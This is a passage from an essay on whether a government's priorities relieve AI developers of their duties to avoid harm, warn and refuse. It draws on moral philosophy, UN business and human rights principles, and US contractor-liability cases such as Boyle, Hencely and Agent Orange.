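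The claim about authority is most persuasive in war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) argues that people accountable to the American public should define the terms of war, not profit-seeking corporations. Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in its dispute with Anthropic. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping a "private veto over lawful operations", but he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. His argument therefore limits the conditions a supplier can attach once it has joined a military project. It doesn't oblige the company to join or give it a reason to keep quiet about a fault.

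Critics of the AI companies also rely on public authority. Khlaaf and Myers West object to developers deciding how much danger everyone else must accept, and it would be odd to hold that view and then let a developer overrule a parliament. But their view still allows a developer to take more care than the law demands, because extra caution doesn't usually impose anything on anyone. It takes something from the public only when it delays something they are entitled to, such as a working air defence.

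The weak point is the inference from the government's decision to the developer's innocence. A government that sets a speed limit of 70 miles an hour knows that more people will die than under a limit of 50. A driver who kills a pedestrian at 65 because he ignored his worn brakes still wrongs her. The government accepted the deaths that happen even when drivers take care, but didn't accept deaths caused by neglected brakes. Similarly, a minister who accepts a 2% chance of a major accident hasn't chosen to leave a fault the developer knows about in a hospital's software, and has probably never heard of it.

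The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) support this reply. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing human rights and should address the harm they are involved in. According to the commentary, companies have this responsibility whether or not the state can or will meet its own human rights obligations, and obeying national law isn't enough to fulfill it. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in June 2011, but they create no new legal obligations. The commentary also treats a company's responsibility as distinct from its legal liability.

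The principles assert this independence more than they argue for it. The best argument is that rights are supposed to protect individuals even when the majority doesn't want to. If a company's responsibility ended whenever the government stopped caring about it, people would lose the protection when they most needed it. A company might object that a dropped drug warning is a product fault, not a human rights abuse. But the principles refer to the International Bill of Human Rights, which includes rights to life and health, and a sedated driver endangers both. Purely financial losses, such as most of Hugging Face's, are harder to treat as human rights abuses.

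The government also remains responsible, because a state and a developer can both be fully responsible for the same injury. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises a report in which the UN human rights office holds that states have direct responsibilities when they use AI in national security and military work, and must also regulate the companies that build it.

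The reply succeeds for the duties not to cause harm and to warn, but on refusal it only narrows the argument. If a parliament votes for a missile defence system, a developer that thinks the policy foolish still has a reason to help, because its fellow citizens are entitled to choose foolish policies. That reason no longer applies when the project is an atrocity, since a majority vote can't excuse helping to commit one. Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights tells companies to treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate. According to the UN commentary, a company can aid and abet an international crime by knowingly giving practical assistance that has a substantial effect on it.

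### People to whom the government does not answer

A government's authority to accept risks for its citizens does not extend to people abroad. An American administration can claim to speak for American voters when it accepts the risk of a faulty model, because they can vote it out of office. A cyclist in Canada whom the model injures had no say in the decision. If Canada's government allowed the model, that might partly justify the risk to her, but the American decision does not.

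The Canadian cyclist also has less protection from other sources. According to the commentary to Principle 2, international human rights law doesn't generally require a state to regulate what its companies do in other countries. But there are strong policy reasons for the state to expect good conduct of them anyway, especially when it supports the companies itself. Under Principle 23, a company has the same responsibility wherever it operates. If the home government hasn't acted and the local regulator has never seen the model's test results, the developer's own care may be her only protection from the fault.

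War is the hard case because states may lawfully expose foreign civilians to some danger when they fight, though only within limits. Under the principles, companies should respect the standards of international humanitarian law in armed conflict, which protect civilians on both sides. An official may weigh foreign lives against military advantage, but a developer can't assume those lives don't matter just because the official didn't mention them.

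### Companies lack the information and the mandate

1. Whether an AI risk is worth taking depends partly on threats that only the government knows about.
2. Nobody has appointed a company to weigh those threats against public safety.
3. Someone who knows less and has no mandate should defer to someone who knows more and has one.
4. Therefore, a developer should accept the government's judgement about the risk.

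The argument that government priorities release a developer from its moral duties is stronger than its critics usually allow. An engineer in California can't tell whether a rival army is about to deploy a new weapon, and the people who can tell may be unable to explain. Arms makers have made a similar argument for decades. They say that states already decide which exports to license, so extra checks by manufacturers would undermine confidence in the licences.

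The arms industry also provides the best evidence against leaving everything to the state. In an information note on the sector, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights identifies problems including rules that let states interpret human rights conditions permissively, a culture of secrecy, and arms companies' failure to examine the effects of what they sell. If a state's checks are weak and outsiders cannot see them, a company that relies on them has checked very little. In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the Working Group explains how the Guiding Principles apply to buying and deploying AI. Under Principles 13 and 17, a company should examine the risks it creates and those its customers create, including customers that are states.

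The government knows more about rivals, but the developer knows more about its model. In the cyclist's case, the testers had seen the fault and the minister had not. Without the test results, a minister cannot properly weigh national advantage against public safety, however good the intelligence about rivals. So if the developer ought to defer to an informed government, it first has to tell the government what it knows about the model. The argument from information therefore strengthens the duty to warn.

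Professional codes reach a similar position. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code, computing professionals should report signs of dangerous systems. They may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, though careless reporting can also do harm. A client with classified information can still overrule an engineer on whether to build, but the engineer must raise any safety concerns first.

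The codes bind individual members, not companies, and many of a developer's staff will belong to neither body. They also do little to support a duty to refuse. The computing code, for instance, doesn't forbid weapons work, and asks people who build intended harm into a system to make sure the harm is ethically justified.

The argument that the state has better information still has some force against refusal, but less. A developer that can't see the intelligence should hesitate to declare a military project unjustified. But it can't confirm that the project is justified either, and if a mistake would mean helping to kill innocent people, uncertainty is a reason to stay out. People with access to the secrets also disagree with one another. Foretek (2026) reports that in October 2026, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials told a court that Anthropic's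 position strengthens the government's global edge in AI. Catholic theologians also supported the company, saying its stance conforms with Catholic teaching.

### What 272 experts said about responsibility

People who think decisions belong with those who know most might want to know whom experts hold responsible for AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries. They ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey anonymously several times and see the group's earlier answers and reasons before each new round. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated responsibility only for the kinds they knew about.

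For each risk, the experts scored seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, scored as one group, received a median of 4 or 5 on most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts rated them and AI users as the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues counted a result as a consensus only if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. Developers' scores met that standard for most risks.

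The experts could give governments a high responsibility score without giving developers a lower one. This is weak evidence against the idea that a company's responsibility shrinks once the state takes charge of a risk. One participant, however, thought governments had even more responsibility than private companies, because governments are ultimately responsible for protecting the public.

The study can't settle whether a government's priorities release a developer from its moral duties, partly because the survey didn't include a government that wanted developers to accept more risk. Experts also gave a single score for responsibility, which the survey defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert could give a developer a 5 because it ought to act, can act, or would otherwise cause the harm, and only the first of these is a moral judgement.

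The panel may also have leaned towards strictness. Some members nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and people who work on AI risk may expect more of developers than other people do. But a perfectly representative panel would leave the same difficulty. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as "largely normative", meaning that it is about values and more data wouldn't resolve it. Even if 272 people agree on a moral claim, the claim is only as good as their reasons. One expert made the good argument that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible would put accountability in the wrong place.

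### Someone else will do it

1. If this developer declines to supply the product, a less careful one will supply it.
2. The public will then be no safer, and may be in more danger.
3. An act that leaves nobody worse off is not wrong.
4. Therefore, this developer does nothing wrong by supplying the product.

Governments make the same argument about rival states when they say China will build whatever America doesn't. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the version individuals use in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (republished in Polish in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). His main example is a scientist who thinks his country shouldn't develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because somebody else would if he didn't. Glover points out that this reasoning would also excuse a contract killer or a concentration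 camp guard, since somebody can always be found for those jobs. He still thinks the argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

Much depends on how likely the replacement is. Suppose that a careful developer's product would injure 10 people a year and a careless rival's version would injure 30. If the careful developer declines, and the chance that the rival steps in is p, the expected number of injuries is 30p. Declining causes less harm than supplying whenever

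30p < 10

which means whenever p is below one in three. At p = 0.9, declining leads to 27 expected injuries instead of 10, and the case for supplying is strong. The sum leaves out whatever good the product does, which would favour supplying. It also relies on an estimate of p by a company that will earn money if p is high.

Glover adds effects that a narrow calculation of consequences misses. The scientist who turns down the job could do something useful instead, and he is free to campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he refuses on principle, his colleagues may reconsider, which they would not do if he had applied and been rejected. Glover pays particular attention to spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same one, as when people lose confidence in a currency and sell it. If one developer drops a safeguard to win a defence contract,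 the next company to insist on that safeguard looks unreasonable, and the one after that may not ask for it. The Delphi panel estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and about 7% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do.

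Glover's principle of divisibility is a good answer to a developer that says its share of some large harm is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Troubled by conscience, they come back a week later and each take a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but everyone still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The principle doesn't help when a developer expects a rival to do precisely what it declines to do, because then the total harm is the same whether or not the developer takes part.

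Fairness may fill part of that gap. If four developers hold out for a safeguard and a fifth accepts the contract without it, the four lose the business and their bargaining position, and the fifth gains at their expense. Glover takes unfairness seriously when it adds to other people's burden, as when one person stops pushing a car that others are pushing uphill. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, raises the objection that unfairness is bad even when it burdens nobody.

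Some people would refuse whatever the consequences. Glover names their view after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover suspects that people who act on this principle protect their own moral purity while others suffer for it. He also admits that side effects don't always defeat the argument for taking part. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might be right to take the job. The same might be true of a small developer in a similar position that is offered a contract.

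Glover's reply therefore narrows the argument without refuting it, but what remains concerns only the duty to refuse. The case for supplying rests on this developer being more careful than its replacement, so a developer that skips precautions because the customer is in a hurry loses that justification. No one else will give the warnings, because only the developer has the test results. If the company in the cyclist's case doesn't disclose the dropped warnings, no rival will tell the hospitals.

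### Ordinary duties yield in an emergency

1. In a grave emergency, preventing disaster takes priority over ordinary duties.
2. The competition over AI is such an emergency, because the losing side could face domination or attack.
3. Therefore, a developer's ordinary duties yield until the danger has passed.

Most people accept some version of the claim about emergencies. In *Political Action* (1973), the American political theorist Michael Walzer describes a politician who believes torture is always wrong. The politician takes office during a colonial war and learns that bombs will go off in apartment buildings within a day. He orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where the bombs are. Walzer thinks the politician may have done the right thing and is still guilty of a serious wrong. He calls this the problem of dirty hands.

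Utilitarians find it incoherent to call someone guilty for giving an order that was the best choice available, although they accept that a decent person may feel terrible about it. Walzer answers that people who break a moral rule don't behave as if it had stopped applying. They make excuses, and an excuse normally admits a fault. In his view, overridden rules "still stand", and he cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that a person who breaks one for good reason may still have a duty to make reparations.

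If Walzer is right, even a real emergency doesn't fully release a developer from its moral duties. Even if the country needed the model at once and two more weeks of testing would have been disastrous, the cyclist still suffered an undeserved broken leg for a benefit that everyone else shares. Somebody owes her compensation and an explanation. Under Principle 22, a company that caused or contributed to the harm should help to put it right. A utilitarian could also support compensation, because a government that has to pay for the injuries its emergencies cause will declare fewer of them.

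Walzer also thinks that politicians may have no right to keep their hands clean, but that this is "not so clearly true of the rest of us". Most of us, he says, probably have a right to avoid jobs in which we might be forced to do terrible things. That supports a developer that declines military work from the start. It gives less support to one that signs a defence contract and then objects, because Walzer's politician owes his supporters something as a result of choosing to run. Walzer and Thayer are closer on this point than one might expect.

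The claim that the AI race is an emergency is much weaker. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that a "supreme emergency" could override even the rules of war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* connects this argument with his earlier paper. His main example was Britain early in the Second World War, and he required the danger to be both imminent and of an extraordinary kind. Sacks said the United States was six to nine months ahead of its rival, and a country in that position doesn't face imminent defeat. Nor is a competition that could last for decades an emergency merely because the stakes are high. The situation would be different if a hostile state were weeks from a weapon that nobody could resist, and officials with evidence of that should say so.

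Even a real emergency overrides only the duties that conflict with responding to it. It might justify releasing a model before the last round of tests, or helping with a project that a company would normally avoid. It could justify delaying a public warning about a software flaw until the people at risk have fixed it, but it would seldom justify hiding the flaw from them, and it never requires leaving them uncompensated for any harm.

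### A priority that outweighs refusal but not warning

Suppose drone attacks on a country's cities kill about 300 people a year, and the defence ministry wants a model that sorts radar signals and could prevent half of those deaths. The developer dislikes military work and would rather decline. Its testers have noticed that in heavy rain the model sometimes mistakes a light aircraft for a drone. They estimate that the ministry will therefore shoot down one civilian plane every five years unless its operators check the signals themselves when it rains.

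If no other supplier is ready, declining would lead to about 150 more deaths a year. The ministry is defending people from unlawful attack, so supplying the model would not make the developer party to a serious wrong, and its distaste for military work counts for little against those deaths. The government's priority therefore outweighs any duty to refuse. It can also justify delivering the model before the rain fault is fixed, but not leaving the fault unfixed once the developer can fix it.

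The priority does not remove the developer's duty to warn. The ministry has the authority to decide, on a night of heavy attacks, that checking by hand is too slow, but it can't make that decision if the developer hasn't disclosed the fault. Under Principle 21, companies should communicate in ways that don't endanger the people affected, and publishing the details would show attackers the advantage of flying in the rain. So the ministry should get the full test results, and pilots should get a notice to keep out of certain areas in bad weather. Pilots across the border need the same notice, and the developer may have to raise this itself, because they don't vote in the ministry's country.

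If the ministry forbids any notice to pilots, the developer could take the matter to an aviation regulator or to legislators with the right clearance. Under Principle 19, it should use whatever influence it has over its customer. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving would do. With 150 lives a year at stake if it leaves, staying is probably right, provided that the developer keeps pressing for the notice and can show that it did. If the silence were likely to kill 200 people a year, staying would be wrong. A developer has a stronger reason to refuse the more completely a government prevents it from warning people.

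## When government orders and contracts shield a developer from lawsuits

Suppose the ministry that bought the radar model is the US Department of War. One rainy night its operators fire at what the model has labelled a drone and kill the pilot of a light aircraft. Her family will struggle to sue the government, because the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for negligence but not over its policy judgements or combat in wartime. So the family sues the developer, which answers that it only supplied what the government wanted.

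That answer, like the minister's remark in the cyclist's case, is not a defence by itself. Some protections could spare the developer the lawsuit or its cost, but what the government must have done first varies greatly from one to another.

### The three-part test in Boyle

In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. The escape hatch opened outward because the military's design specifications required it (Clark 2017, *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption*). Boyle's family could not sue the United States or the officials who had approved the hatch. His father sued the manufacturer, United Technologies, and a jury awarded $725,000.

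In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that federal law can block a claim like this one. The majority reasoned that if a manufacturer had to pay whenever a jury disliked a design the military had chosen, it would refuse to build the design or would charge more for it. The government would then pay, through higher prices, for a decision that Congress had protected from lawsuits. To use the government contractor defence, a supplier must prove that:

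1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications for the equipment;
2. the equipment conformed to those specifications;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the United States did not.

The *Boyle* defence also applies to suits by civilians. The majority gave the example of a civilian suing a fighter plane's maker over engine noise. The dead pilot's family therefore can't avoid the defence by pointing out that she was not a soldier.

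Lower courts disagree about whether the defence covers products with no military use. The federal appeals court for California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, has limited it to military equipment. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania applied it in 1993 to an ambulance built for a federal agency. If the developer in the cyclist's case had sold its leaflet-writing tool to federal veterans' hospitals, its ability to raise the defence could have depended on which court heard the case.

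European law gives suppliers less protection. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. A specification in a purchase contract is not a legal requirement, so a ministry's purchase order would not ordinarily shield the supplier.

### Whether a general-purpose model passes

The test concerns how the developer must build the model, but an "any lawful use" clause describes only what the customer may do with it. A ministry that buys the same model as the hospitals is buying a stock product. In *Boyle*, the majority imagined an official ordering stock helicopters by model number, whose hatches happen to open outward, and thought that the government would have no significant interest in that feature. In the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas confirmed that federal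 law would generally not block a suit over a stock model, or over a defect that the government's specifications did not address.

Customising a model for the government can change whether the contract shields the developer. Suppose military engineers review a list of requests that the ordinary model refuses, and the contract requires a version that answers them. If that version then helps someone plan an attack that the ordinary model would have refused to discuss, the government chose the feature that caused the harm. The same contract would not shield the developer if the customised version mistook an aircraft for a drone, because nobody specified that error. A court has to check whether the specification covers the defect the plaintiff complains of.

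Developers will often write the specifications themselves, since few officials know how to describe a neural network's behaviour precisely. It has become less certain that an official's signature on the developer's draft is enough to protect the developer. Thomas summarised *Boyle* as requiring "precise specifications", without the word "reasonably". Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*, an alert from a law firm that advises contractors, objects that *Boyle* also protects reasonably precise terms that the government merely reviewed and approved. The omission may mean little, because the majority was describing the *Boyle* test and did not claim to change it, but plaintiffs' lawyers will quote the stricter version.

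A renewed contract may protect the developer from lawsuits more than the original one. In 1993 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Air Force had approved a part's design by reordering the part after learning of its fault. If the Department of War learns about the rain fault and then buys another year of the same model unchanged, the developer can argue that the government has approved the model's design, including the fault.

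Conformity is harder to prove than it sounds, because a model's behaviour is statistical. Suppose the contract allows the radar model to mislabel 2 in every 1,000 light aircraft as drones. If the model tracks 20,000 light aircraft in a year and mislabels 20, half the 40 permitted, it conforms, and the shot that killed the pilot followed from an error rate that the government had accepted. But the contract may apply the limit separately to each kind of weather. In that case, if 15 of the 20 mistakes occurred among 1,000 flights in heavy rain, the error rate there is more than seven times the limit, and the defence fails. A developer also risks losing the defence if it updates the model after the ministry's acceptance tests, because the government approved the old version.

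The warning requirement exists because a supplier would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers. Disclosing a danger could lose it the contract, and the defence would still protect it if it kept quiet. The requirement removes this incentive only in the supplier's dealings with the state. A developer that gives the Department of War its full test results therefore meets the requirement even if it tells pilots nothing, and warning every pilot is no substitute for telling the department.

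Courts have also generally asked what the supplier actually knew, not what it should have found out. A developer that never tested its radar model in the rain does not know of the fault, so it has nothing to pass on. The defence therefore gives a supplier no reason to look for dangers, although a jury might treat the failure to test as negligence if the defence fails on another ground.

The pilot's family might do better to drop the complaint about the model's design and sue over the failure to warn her. Several appeals courts treat the two claims separately and let a contractor use the defence against a failure-to-warn claim only if the government made its own decision about the warnings, for instance by dictating their content. If the department had no view about telling pilots, the developer could have told them, and the claim can go ahead. If the department forbade any notice, the developer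 has a much better defence, so the state's secrecy protects the company even where the public needed a warning.

### Contractors that did what the government told them

*Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940) protects contractors that carry out a project on the government's behalf. The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River to improve navigation, and the dikes washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable. The company would have been liable if it had exceeded its authority or if the government had no power to grant that authority, but neither was true.

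For decades contractors called this protection "derivative sovereign immunity", as if the government's immunity passed down to anyone it hired. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that description in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. GEO runs a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees had to clean its common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and could do other work for $1 a day. They sued under a federal ban on forced labour and a state rule against unjust enrichment. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* (2026) puts the two groups at about 60,000 detainees.

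The trial judge found that the government's contract had not required GEO to adopt these policies. GEO had developed them itself and "far exceeded its contractual obligations", according to the opinion on FindLaw. GEO appealed at once, arguing that an immunity is a right not to stand trial. Justice Elena Kagan answered that *Yearsley* protects a contractor only when it has acted lawfully, so *Yearsley* is a defence on the merits. All nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait for a final judgment before appealing, though Justice Samuel Alito gave different reasons.

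The ruling concerns when a contractor can appeal, and that timing is worth a lot of money. The detainees sued in 2014, and GEO's appeal delayed the case for more than three years after the trial judge's 2022 decision. An AI developer that loses on *Yearsley* before trial can no longer appeal right away. It must first hand over its documents and face a jury, which gives it a stronger reason to settle.

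A developer could rely on *Yearsley* if an agency lawfully ordered it to switch off a particular safeguard for a particular unit and somebody sued over that. Wiley, a law firm, argues in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* that a contractor following government direction is in a stronger position than one using its own operational judgement. *Yearsley* will seldom fit the way companies build models, because they choose the training data, decide which behaviour to discourage and set the release date, usually without any official's involvement. An "any lawful use" clause also permits uses without directing them, and it doesn't cover illegal projects.

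### Contractors that ignored their instructions

On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, blew himself up at Bagram, the largest US base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. Nayeb worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American engineering company, under a military programme that required contractors to hire Afghans. The military had vetted and approved him despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But Fluor was supposed to keep him in constant view outside his work site. Instead, it let him check out tools he didn't need, which he used to build the bomb. He then went undetected for nearly an hour before the attack. Army investigators named Fluor's lack of reasonable supervision as the main contributing factor.

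Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted Nayeb before Nayeb could reach a larger crowd, and the explosion fractured Hencely's skull. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts ruled against him, reasoning that state tort law does not apply in combat, even if the contractor disobeyed its orders.

The Supreme Court revived the claim in April 2026 by six votes to three. Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision barred the suit, and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what the plaintiff complains of. He relied on an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air-conditioning unit and specifies its cooling capacity but not its construction. State law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can provide both the feature and the specified cooling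 capacity. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised.

Hencely's case makes it hard to argue that work for the military excuses a developer generally. The war in Afghanistan did not excuse Fluor, and a race with China does not excuse an AI developer either. Thomas cited a Second World War case in which a state's minimum milk price applied to a dairy supplying soldiers on a base, even though Congress alone may raise armies. He added that "Congress knows full well how" to protect contractors when it wants to, as it has for companies that carry out atomic weapons tests.

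But the majority accepted, for the sake of argument, that federal law may block a suit when the challenged action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". Firing without checking the signal by hand was that kind of decision. The pilot's family should therefore base its case on the developer's own decisions, such as delivering the model without mentioning the rain.

Alito, in dissent, thought this separation would fail in practice. Fluor had announced that it would blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, and it might demand sensitive documents and question commanders to prove it. A jury could end up judging military strategy. The same would happen with the radar model, since the developer's best witness is the officer who turned off manual checks to save time. Alito's objection is serious, but it supports protecting the evidence. It doesn't explain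 why Hencely should lose the whole case because Fluor wanted to blame the military.

Fluor can still win, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that the company may now argue that the Army expressly or tacitly approved what it did. The article also reports that contractors are reconsidering their prices. Tacit approval would be a natural argument for AI developers too, because officials who use a model every day see many of its faults and keep using it.

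Congress could also reverse the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists options ranging from blocking all suits over combat activities to protecting only contractors that followed specific commands. The Trump administration had asked the justices to side with Fluor, yet its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to remedy all harm from their models. The two positions are compatible because only the first concerned combat, and together they would leave a developer answerable to the cyclist but not to the pilot.

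### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order issued under the Act. The protection lasts even if a court later declares the order invalid.

This protection applies most clearly when a customer sues over a delayed order. If the government compels a developer to give the Department of War its computing capacity for three months, and hospitals lose their discharge-letter tool as a result, they can't recover damages for the interruption.

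One appeals court interpreted the Act's protection from lawsuits broadly. In the 1960s McDonnell Douglas delivered passenger jets late to Eastern Air Lines because officials wanted military aircraft for Vietnam first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In 1976 the appeals court overturned the award and held that the Act could excuse delays caused by informal requests as well as formal orders, because the officials making the requests had the power to compel compliance.

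Whether section 707 also defeats a claim for a physical injury is unsettled. Its words seem broad enough to do so. If the government ordered immediate delivery of the radar model and so prevented the last round of tests, a death from the rain fault would result at least indirectly from compliance. But in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) the government urged a narrow reading, under which the section protects a company only from customers whose orders it has displaced. The Supreme Court decided the case without choosing between the two readings. The narrow one fits the purpose of a statute about who gets supplies first. On either reading the developer must show that the order caused the harm, so an order to deliver quickly wouldn't protect a company from liability for concealing its test results.

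A general declaration that an industry is important does not count as an order. When workers at a Tyson meat plant in Iowa died of Covid-19 in 2020, their families sued in state court. Tyson tried to move the case to federal court, citing the government's support for keeping meat plants open and a presidential order under the Act. An appeals court refused in 2021 because the order came after the workers had caught the disease, and because encouraging an important industry did not mean that Tyson was acting for the government. The ruling concerned which court should hear the case, not section 707, but the company in the cyclist's case would face the same objection, and its facts are much weaker than Tyson's.

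The Act's liability shield, section 707, is permanent, but the power to issue priority orders has an expiry date, which Congress has moved many times. A 2018 renewal extended the power to 30 September 2025, and a shorter extension appears to have carried it to 30 September 2026. Officials threatened to use the power against Anthropic in February 2026. Anyone who relies on a later order should first check that Congress had renewed the power by then. If the power had lapsed, the company would have to argue that section 707 covers orders issued with no authority at all, as well as orders with some legal flaw. A court might accept that argument from a company that complied in good faith, but no company has to obey an order that no statute supports.

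### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 2001, suppliers worried that one failure of a bomb detector could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. The seller has to apply to the Department of Homeland Security before an attack. It must show, among other things, that the technology works, that the potential liability is extremely large or impossible to estimate, and that the seller would probably hold the product back without protection.

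The Act gives sellers two levels of protection. If the department designates a product, injured people can sue only in federal court, can't claim punitive damages, and can't recover more in total than the insurance that the department required the seller to carry. If the department also certifies the product, a court presumes that the seller has the government contractor defence. A plaintiff can rebut that presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in its application. A seller doesn't need a government customer for either level, so metal detectors sold to a football stadium can qualify.

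If the department required $50 million of insurance and an attack caused $2 billion in losses, the cap would limit victims to 2.5 cents for every dollar lost, and the seller would have little financial reason to prevent losses above that amount.

The SAFETY Act's shield applies only if the secretary of homeland security declares that the event was an act of terrorism. After a gunman fired on a Las Vegas music festival in 2017, the hotel company MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking courts to rule that the Act blocked their claims because the festival's security firm had approval under it. The secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court decided whether the Act blocked the claims.

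Most frontier models would not qualify, because the Act covers technology that someone designed, modified or bought for the specific purpose of preventing terrorism or limiting its effects. A developer might still obtain approval for a narrower product, such as a model that screens baggage images, or for the filter that stops its chatbot from helping with biological weapons. If the filter were approved, the cap would apply to claims by victims of a biological attack that the filter had failed to stop the attacker. Approval would not affect the cyclist's claim, nor would it affect Hugging Face's unless the secretary declared the breach an act of terrorism.

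### Government promises to pay

Indemnity changes who pays for a lawsuit but does not block it. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorise agencies to make contract promises that other laws would forbid, if that would help the national defence. Agencies use it to promise to cover a contractor's losses beyond its insurance from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks". In 1998 the Army gave this protection to the maker of its anthrax vaccine.

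The contract has to define the risk, so an agency could cover a model's use in helping to control missiles but not its use in payroll. The promise does not cover wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's senior managers. The company could lose its cover if a senior manager knew about the rain fault and deliberately hid it, but not because of an engineer's careless mistake.

A government promise to cover the developer's liability is by far the best arrangement for the pilot's family, who keep their claim against a defendant that can certainly pay. But taxpayers bear the cost, and the developer has less to lose from carelessness. AI companies have good reason to ask for such a promise because, as Eastland describes, their liability is unsettled.

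### Agent Orange

The US military sprayed Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with highly toxic dioxin, over Vietnam between 1962 and 1971 to destroy crops and the forest that hid enemy troops. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for cancers and birth defects in their children could not sue the government, so they sued the chemical companies that had made it under government orders.

Seven companies settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial was due to start. Judge Jack Weinstein thought the veterans had little chance of proving that the herbicide had caused their illnesses. With interest, the fund paid about $197 million in cash to some 52,000 veterans or their survivors, an average of roughly $3,800 each. Other money went to services for veterans' families.

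Weinstein dismissed the claims of those who had refused the settlement, for lack of evidence of causation. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the result on the ground that the companies were government contractors and the military had known at least as much about the dangers as the manufacturers had. In 2008 the same court applied *Boyle* and rejected the claims of veterans who had fallen ill after the settlement fund ran out. On the same day it rejected a suit by Vietnamese victims, who had also argued that the spraying broke international law.

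Two of the companies, Hercules and Thompson, asked the government to repay about $22 million of settlement costs, arguing that it had forced them to produce the herbicide. In *Hercules*, the Supreme Court ruled against them. The majority held that Section 707 could give a company a defence to a lawsuit but contained no promise to repay a company that settled. It added that Congress would not have needed to pass laws like the one on hazardous risks if agencies made such promises by implication.

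The Agent Orange litigation suggests that people harmed by AI will receive small, late payments wherever causation is hard to prove. A soldier who believes that a model's faulty medical advice damaged his health would have to prove the link, and would need the model's records to do so. Congress eventually helped Vietnam veterans in 1991 by making it easier for them to get disability benefits for diseases linked to the herbicide. The Vietnamese claimants could not vote for members of Congress, and a civilian abroad injured by a military AI system would probably be in a similar position.

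The chemical companies that made Agent Orange won on the contractor defence partly because the military had studied dioxin itself. A frontier developer usually knows far more about its model than any customer does, so it will find the defence's warning requirement harder to meet unless it has disclosed its test results.

### The telephone companies

After September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without warrants, and telephone companies helped. When newspapers reported the programme in late 2005, customers began to sue, starting with a case against AT&T in January 2006. More than 40 lawsuits were soon under way. One of the privacy statutes guarantees a successful plaintiff at least $1,000, so ten million customers would have been owed at least $10 billion if they had won.

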